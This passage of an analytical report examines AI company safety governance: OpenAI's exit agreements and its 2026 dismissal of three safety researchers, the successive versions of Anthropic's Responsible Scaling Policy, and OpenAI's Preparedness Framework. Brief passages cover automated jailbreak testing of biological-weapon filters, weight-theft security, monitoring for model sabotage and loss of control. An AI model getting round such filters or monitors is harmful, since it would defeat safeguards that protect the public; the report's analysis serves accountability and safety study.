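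The signed papers are consistent with either view of what Altman knew. They do rule out the idea that the terms were the work of junior staff, since at least four senior people had signed some part of the arrangement.

### Whether OpenAI released former staff

After the documents appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed "a standard exit agreement". It said it would tell them that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so, and that it was releasing them from the duty not to criticise the company. Bloomberg reported a similar promise.

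Sceptics noticed that OpenAI had not said "all" former employees. They also saw that the promise would be hard to check, because anyone OpenAI had left out would still be bound by the agreement and could not safely complain. A few public thank-yous from people who had received the email would therefore be little evidence that nobody had been left out.

Piper, who had many of the former staff as sources, later wrote that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely retracted the terms. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. She said these people included Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, and probably Anthropic's leaders. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but could reliably get a release by writing to OpenAI's human resources department.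 OpenAI therefore appears to have largely kept its promise, although the mutual agreements seem to have stayed in place.

On 4 June, a group of AI company insiders called for better protection for whistleblowers. In reply, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Staff could use the hotline to warn the company, but the exit agreements had restricted what people could say to anyone outside it.

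In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, that they had filed a complaint about OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements, which they alleged were illegal. SEC rules forbid companies to use such agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the agency. OpenAI's promise about equity did not resolve this issue, because someone free to criticise the company on social media might still believe that a confidentiality agreement prevented them from going to a regulator.

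Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. Whistleblower Network News reported that they asked about the company's employee agreements, safety commitments and cybersecurity. Senator Chuck Grassley then sent his own letter, which Press Herald (2024) described as part of a growing demand for OpenAI to prove that it was not silencing staff.

A letter to Altman from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan gives an example of why outsiders need former staff to be able to speak. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee described what had happened. Under the terms that Vox reported, a former employee who said this publicly might have risked their equity.

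### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's treatment of people who speak to outsiders became an issue again on 1 October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

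OpenAI first said it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a spokesperson then described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken. On 9 October, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers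 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI kept the same central charge throughout and broadened it without making it more specific.

The three researchers gave more detail in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in public comments.

| Researcher | Why OpenAI dismissed them, by their own account | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him in person but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies "as they then stood" |
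| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | "Speaking too much to third-party safety organisations" | Board members and executives knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak's account conflicts with OpenAI's public position. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. A dismissal letter might have settled what OpenAI told Korbak, but he says he got the reason only verbally.

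In the same week, a research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company had "always encouraged" staff to raise safety concerns and speak out. This claim is hard to reconcile with exit terms that, until May 2024, forbade people to criticise OpenAI after they left. It could still be true of current employees, whom the memo was mainly about.

Later in October, the Wall Street Journal reported how the investigation had worked, in a story summarised by Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a design in OpenAI's Astra model that made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Suspecting a leak, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted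 messaging app. The team reportedly found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company.

These details make OpenAI's suspicion easier to understand, but they don't show that anyone leaked anything. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues denied being The Information's source and argued that the article had damaged their own efforts to persuade companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. They did not mention Signal or the phone checks.

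Their denial has also become broader, or at least reporters have described it more broadly. In the letter, they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". By the end of the month, Constantin reported them as saying they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company (*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, but the second would be false if they had shared even one confidential document with an outsider.

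On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also complained about an earlier reply from OpenAI, dated 31 August. That reply did not mention that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

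Much of the dispute depends on what OpenAI's rules allowed in September. OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies". The researchers say the company was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. A dated copy of those rules could show who is closer to the truth, as the separation letter did in 2024. It may be harder to find out what the researchers told Greenblatt, because if the messages have disappeared, the only evidence may be the memories of the people who exchanged them.

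## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic keeps the old versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on its website with a list of changes and, for some versions, its own redline marking the edits. Outsiders can therefore usually tell what Anthropic changed and when, but they disagree about whether it described the changes fairly and whether it misled people who had relied on the first version's central promise. Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

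### The promise of September 2023

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting on their own. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and theft.

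Anthropic wrote in the policy that following this scheme implied a commitment to pause. If a model in training had passed the tests for ASL-3 while the company still had only ASL-2 security, Anthropic would have had to stop until the stronger security was ready, whatever OpenAI or Google was doing. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen its rules after consulting governments.

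Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 for later. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that it would always know the next point at which it had to stop.

### Version 2.0, October 2024

The second version kept the main promise but loosened many of the rules that supported it. Instead of running tests fixed in advance, staff now had to argue that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, using whatever tests they thought best. The maximum time allowed between full rounds of testing rose from three months to six. Anthropic also dropped a required sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now trigger further tests instead of automatically triggering ASL-3.

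In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the three-month schedule had made teams test often instead of testing well. It didn't mention there that it had just missed this schedule. On a separate web page, Anthropic admitted to four shortfalls under the first policy:

- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
- It had replaced its placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
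- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these had made its models much less safe. It responded to the late tests and the missing buffer partly by relaxing the rules. That may have been sensible, because its methods couldn't measure such a buffer with confidence. But people who read only the changelog would not have learned that Anthropic was relaxing rules it had failed to follow.

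SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, called the update a step backwards because general descriptions had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards. The changelog also omitted a footnote in which Anthropic said that if another developer passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, it might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. The policy already contained the main idea of the 2026 rewrite, although few people would have found it.

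### Version 2.1 and the undefined levels

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI that does AI research into two, one for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that could dramatically speed up progress.

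In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. According to the changelog, keeping the promise would have added "unnecessary complexity", since dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels. Anthropic's web page on the update described the new thresholds and the replacement promise, which was to reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards went up a level, but it didn't mention the old promise. Someone relying on the web page would have thought that the update only added commitments.

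The reason is plausible, since a model can be good at biology and poor at research. But Anthropic could have defined the next threshold separately for each area. The old promise also became more important because Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards less than two months later, in May 2025, and by then the 2023 policy would have required tests for ASL-4.

Anthropic has since described the promise more weakly. It called the promise "a commitment" in its changelog for version 2.1, but in the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left the later levels largely undefined and "hoped to develop them in more detail".

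### Version 2.2, eight days before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously, the only insiders explicitly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and published a redline.

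Anthropic made a substantive argument in the changelog that the main biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model. It said they are more likely to get one by finding a *jailbreak*, a way of tricking the model past its safeguards, than through a theft. It added that only a "relatively small number" of employees might be able to steal a model.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, questioned whether the change was minor. He pointed out that the security standard would no longer require protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. He guessed that these employees were a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. Greenblatt and Anthropic may be counting different people, since many employees may have access but few may be able to copy the weights unnoticed. Anthropic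 hasn't published how many employees are in either group.

Anthropic did not explain in the changelog why it made the change that week. Staff may have found the ambiguity while checking whether the company met the standard, or they may have found that it did not. In either case, Anthropic narrowed the standard just before the company first had to meet it.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

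Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026, the same day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum. The rewrite was probably not a response to that meeting, because the ultimatum concerned customer terms and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the new policy's goals to 19 February.

Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models below an acceptable level regardless of what others do. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At each capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not contribute to a catastrophe. It calls these recommendations its "north star" but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

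The difference is greatest for the most advanced systems. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even users backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its chief executive could not misuse the model, and that nobody has trained the model, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan at that point is to finish several security and monitoring projects and publish the results, but it does not guarantee that these projects will be enough.

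Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 of the policy defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
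| There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs | Does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it | No promise to delay |

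Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and can't show that it is safe. Fernhill, the fictional developer, is three months behind and takes few precautions. The first reason for delay in the table doesn't apply, because Fernhill will soon have a similar model. The second doesn't apply either, because Fernhill takes so few precautions. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to pause in this case.

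The new policy also leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is in doubt, whereas the old one favoured caution. Under version 2.0, staff had to assume that a model might be above a threshold unless they could show that it was safely below. Under version 3.0, Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before any duty to delay applies, and it admits that in many cases it will not have enough information.

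In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The exception can also apply when a competitor hasn't caught up yet but is likely to soon.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Whether this is right depends largely on how much a second dangerous model adds to the risk from the first. It might add little if anyone could already misuse the first, but a lot if the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, since each such system is another chance for that to happen. A public halt by a leading company might also persuade governments to act, which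 was one purpose of the original thresholds.

### The roadmap, Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of publication. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

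Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. The report explains whether each model's benefits justify its risks. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects a majority of its directors, must also approve the report. Anthropic must then also publish its analysis of the competition, so it can't rely on this argument without disclosing it.

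Version 3.0 requires outside review of a report only if a model is highly capable and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside researcher could not tell whether to agree with it. Amodei, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust decides whether this is so. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see nearly the whole report and can publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. About once a year, another outside party must check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

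These are useful additions, and the earlier versions had nothing as thorough as the Risk Reports. But they mostly require Anthropic to explain its decisions, whereas the 2023 policy required it to make a particular one. In a second post titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that "the central principle is trust", since Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

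### Different reasons for the same rewrite

The changelog for version 2.0 was more than a page long. The changelog for version 3.0 is two sentences, which call it "a comprehensive rewrite" and link to the announcement. Anthropic also did not list a redline for version 3.0.

The announcement never uses the word "pause". Anthropic explains in it that three things had made the old design unworkable:

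1. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.
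2. US politics had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to require the same safeguards of everyone.
3. One company could not meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic's example was SL5, the top level in a security scale from the research organisation RAND, which RAND calls "currently not possible".

The third reason is weaker than it looks. In the new policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with" SL4, one level below SL5, even for AI that can automate research. Even if SL5 is impossible, a company might still be able to meet the standard Anthropic now recommends. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so most of its difficulties were ones it expected in the future.

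Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a simpler reason, saying that with AI advancing so fast, it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic makes the same argument more carefully in the policy itself, where it calls the situation "a collective action problem" that "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The announcement contains much less about the role of competition.

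Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the old policy also put pressure on people to declare models below a threshold. If crossing a threshold means stopping the company's main work, staff have a strong reason to find that a model has not crossed it.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention this pressure. It describes the difficulty as scientific and says the company took precautions when it was unsure. An update from two weeks earlier fits parts of both accounts. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and needed judgements "more subjective than we would like". Pressure could distort that kind of judgement, but Anthropic also voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what crossing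 the threshold would have required.

These reasons are compatible, but each suggests different conditions under which Anthropic might restore the pause. Better tests would resolve the ambiguity, and new laws could bind every company. If competition is the main reason, better tests would not help, because Anthropic could be certain that a model was dangerous and still see no point in stopping alone. Karnofsky's reason is an argument against severe consequences at any threshold, unless someone outside the company decides when a model has crossed it.

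### Whether the policy was ever binding

Also on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said Anthropic staff had told him the policy was binding. Karnofsky and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, say it was always meant to change and to do most of its good by leading to regulation.

The published texts support Habryka's account of what Anthropic promised. The 2023 policy included an explicit commitment to pause. In March and May 2025, Anthropic still opened versions 2.1 and 2.2 by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It did not describe this commitment as an aspiration or make it depend on new laws.

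Karnofsky and Hubinger are right that Anthropic always reserved the power to change the policy. Under the 2023 text, the board could approve changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. But Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests. A reader in 2023 would have expected revisions, but probably not the removal of the main promise.

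Earlier statements also show that regulation was part of the idea from the start. In November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit, Amodei called responsible scaling policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. A month earlier, Hubinger's post *RSPs are pauses done right* had described a plan in which companies would first commit to stop scaling at certain levels of capability, and governments would then base laws on those commitments. The companies' own promise to stop was also part of the idea, and Hubinger did not present it as something to drop if governments failed to act.

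Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "binding". The policy could bind Anthropic's staff, who had to follow it until the board changed it, without binding the board. An employee who told Habryka that the policy was binding could have been right about the staff and still given him the wrong impression about the company. What people at Anthropic told Habryka privately is hard to check, but it probably matters more than the policy's text, because he could read the update clause himself. If they assured him that the company would not drop the pause, the clause doesn't excuse them. If they only meant that Anthropic took the rules seriously, he may have heard a stronger promise than they made.

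Neither side disputes that Anthropic had the power to make the change. Outsiders could not enforce the promise, so private assurances would have mattered a lot to people deciding whether to work at Anthropic or defend it.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Its short descriptions of the revisions leave out some of the changes between versions 3.0 and 3.4.

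| Version | Anthropic's description | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Clarifies the threshold for automated research, the use of internal feedback on Risk Reports, and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Version 3.0 required feedback from "separate internal reviewers". The later text requires only that Anthropic ask for internal feedback |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and requires regular briefings for it | Anthropic previously only had to consult the Trust on the choice of reviewers, so this is a clear strengthening |
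| 3.3 (26 May) | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" | The model must now be able to replace a scarce expert, not just help a team significantly. But the weapon need only be as destructive as COVID-19, not far worse |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Makes five changes, including another revision of the automated research threshold | This threshold also defines "highly capable", so it controls both promises to delay and the required outside review |

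Anthropic's accounts of version 3.1 differ. On its web page, Anthropic listed two minor updates that it said did not significantly change the substance. In the changelog, it lists three, including one on internal feedback, and acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold. In the new wording on pauses, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one even where the policy doesn't require it. This answers critics who thought it had ruled out pausing on its own, but it adds little to the promise because a company is always free to pause.

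In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's example, companies normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective computing power grows 9-fold in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

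Anthropic also specified that the second test concerns the actual pace of progress. If the pace would have halved because companies had run out of easy improvements, but AI tools doubled it again, the overall pace would be unchanged. The model would then not cross the threshold on this test, even though AI was responsible for half the progress. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, while the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration. That distinction is fair if the danger is speed, but less reassuring if the danger is that people no longer understand or control the research AI systems do for them.

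Two smaller changes narrowed what Anthropic must disclose about risks and to whom. It must now give unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Version 3.0 also required it to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only by its staff posed significant new risks of any kind the policy covers. In version 3.4, only risks from misaligned AI or automated research trigger this requirement for such models, so Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis of a model that was newly dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. The closest description of this change in the changelog is that Anthropic "refines" its approach to these updates. However, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public reports.

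Version 3.4 was still the latest on the policy's web page when Anthropic updated that page on 2 December 2026.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Shortly before SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can therefore break a promise in the scaling policy without necessarily violating its legal duty to follow the compliance framework, although the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply.

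Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, criticised this arrangement in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his charges, including that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main one, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Gallagher of the Midas Project also called the second framework thinner. SB 53 requires frameworks to address internal use, but a framework can do so and still commit the company to very little.

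Internal use matters because a company's staff can often use its most powerful models long before the public can. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers some of these models through the Risk Reports. If Calvin is right, Anthropic made its stronger promises about these models in the document that California can't directly enforce.

Anthropic says in the scaling policy that it wants to keep the document focused on its most important measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" more broadly than the law does, to include threats to humanity's existence. Amodei replied to Calvin directly and, in Mowshowitz's summary, defended both the second framework and the changes in version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

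A company that revises its policy every few weeks has reason to keep it separate from a legal document. But SB 53 allows a company to make revisions if it justifies them, and Anthropic already publishes a description of each change to its scaling policy. Using that policy as the legal framework would probably have required somewhat fuller explanations, but the larger difference would have been that Anthropic risked a fine for breaking it.

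Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic should be judged by what it has given up for safety. His examples included its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, its strict filters on biological questions, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and its dispute with the Pentagon. He also argued that Anthropic's example does far more to raise industry standards if the company is at the frontier. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices were sacrifices but thought that other considerations had forced some of them. The choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't address Calvin's specific complaint about internal deployments. Anthropic could meet that complaint by adding a binding rule to the second framework.

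### Progress on the roadmap and reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called "Model 2". Even if Anthropic published no reports in between, the August report would meet the six-month limit if it appeared by the 24th. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low.

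The record on the roadmap is mixed. Anthropic logs each change to its goals and last revised the list on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | Done by 2 April |
| Finish the first phase of those projects | Moved from 15 May to 30 September, then reported as "broadly achieved" on 19 October |
| Write an internal report on data retention | Done on 29 March. Anthropic later decided not to set a follow-up goal |
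| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | Met in July, in Anthropic's view, by its Advanced AI Framework |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants in its bug bounty do | Done on 6 October, almost three months early |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave | Retired in October after partial completion |

The evidence is clearest for the jailbreak goal. Anthropic tested an automated system on 8 questions about biological weapons against 3 generations of its filters, for a total of 24 contests. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has promised to publish more detail.

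The delay to the security projects is harder to judge. Anthropic said it had moved people to a broader security effort that would do more good, which is a change of priorities rather than an admission of failure. When it reported success in October, it said it had mostly built and tested prototype environments and had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It did not give a completion date, so readers can't tell from the log whether it met the September deadline.

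For the constitution, Anthropic had planned to check samples of its training data and to challenge its own arguments that its models were safe. It stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also admitted, in the eleventh entry of a twelve-entry log, that it had challenged its arguments less extensively than it intended. Dropping the checks may be reasonable, but failing to challenge its arguments as planned is the sort of unmet goal that the roadmap was supposed to discourage.

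The roadmap also still describes the threshold for new biological weapons in the words of version 3.0, five months after version 3.3 replaced them. Someone who relied on the roadmap would expect extra protections at a different point than the current policy sets.

By 15 December 2026, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 1 January 2027, it aims to automate some investigations of cyberattacks and to keep central records of all its critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for signs of sabotage or theft.

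Anthropic's promises about the most advanced models may matter sooner than those about publications. In the roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its stock market listing. If Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the automated research threshold, it will have to decide whether either of its remaining promises to delay applies, and any heavily redacted Risk Report on that model will need an outside reviewer.

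## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has published two versions of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework: a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Anthropic's critics could usually compare one text with the next, but in 2026 OpenAI's critics mostly argued with the company about what version 2 meant. In February, OpenAI and its critics disagreed over a coding model the company had just released. In August, OpenAI had to decide what version 2 required for Astra, a model so good at hacking that it might have crossed the framework's highest threshold.

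### From four risk levels to two

In the beta, OpenAI (2023) tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. Staff would score each danger as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores with safeguards were all medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower.

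Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, and both describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of route to such harm "with no ready precedent".

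| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked dangers | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only with a score of medium or lower after safeguards | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only with a score of high or lower after safeguards | At Critical, OpenAI must halt until it has specified good enough safeguards |
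| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | "Deprioritized" |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

OpenAI's old limit of "medium risk" applied to a model's score with safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model once safeguards had brought its score down to that limit. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) makes the new rule on release sound looser than it is by contrasting it with the old limit.

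OpenAI made a bigger change to how it would check the safeguards. Under the beta, staff would repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this "totally inadequate", because a model may refuse a plain question but answer it when jailbroken. Version 2 requires a separate Safeguards Report on how well the safeguards work. AI Lab Watch thought this more sensible but complained that OpenAI had not specified how much assurance would be enough.

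### OpenAI's reasons and the changes it left out

OpenAI (2025) had announced in February, just before the Paris summit, that it was revising the framework. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It added in the framework itself that its models would soon be capable enough to create a real risk of severe harm. Both are good reasons to revise the framework, because they describe something OpenAI had learned about its models.

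OpenAI wrote in the change log that it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is odd, because medium had been the highest score at which it could release a model. OpenAI may have meant that nothing happened when a model moved from low to medium.

The change log has twelve entries, but it doesn't mention several changes to the thresholds themselves:

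- **Cybersecurity.** A Critical model once had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2 it need only do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is much easier to reach and so makes the rule stricter.
- **Biology.** A model that helped anyone at all to make a known biological weapon had counted as Critical. In version 2 such a model is only High, so OpenAI could keep developing it.
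- **Self-improvement.** The beta's example of Critical research ability was finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power a task needs. Version 2 requires a superhuman research agent, or a whole generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

OpenAI announced the rewrite but not these edits, and not all of them favour the company. The cybersecurity edit mattered most, because Astra might not have met the old wording.

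OpenAI also weakened its promises about outside and internal checks. The change log lists the decision on safety drills but not the removal of the promise of independent audits. AI Lab Watch called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest", because in its view OpenAI had ignored the audit promise. Version 2 no longer names the Preparedness team, which the beta required to send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board.

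Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer had to test fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI had not followed the old rule on testing them. If so, the weaker policy matched what OpenAI was already doing.

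### Persuasion and careless rivals

The removal of persuasion drew the most public criticism. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change looked like a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution pointed to children and people under authoritarian governments. But an unnamed safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. AI Lab Watch also thought it was right.

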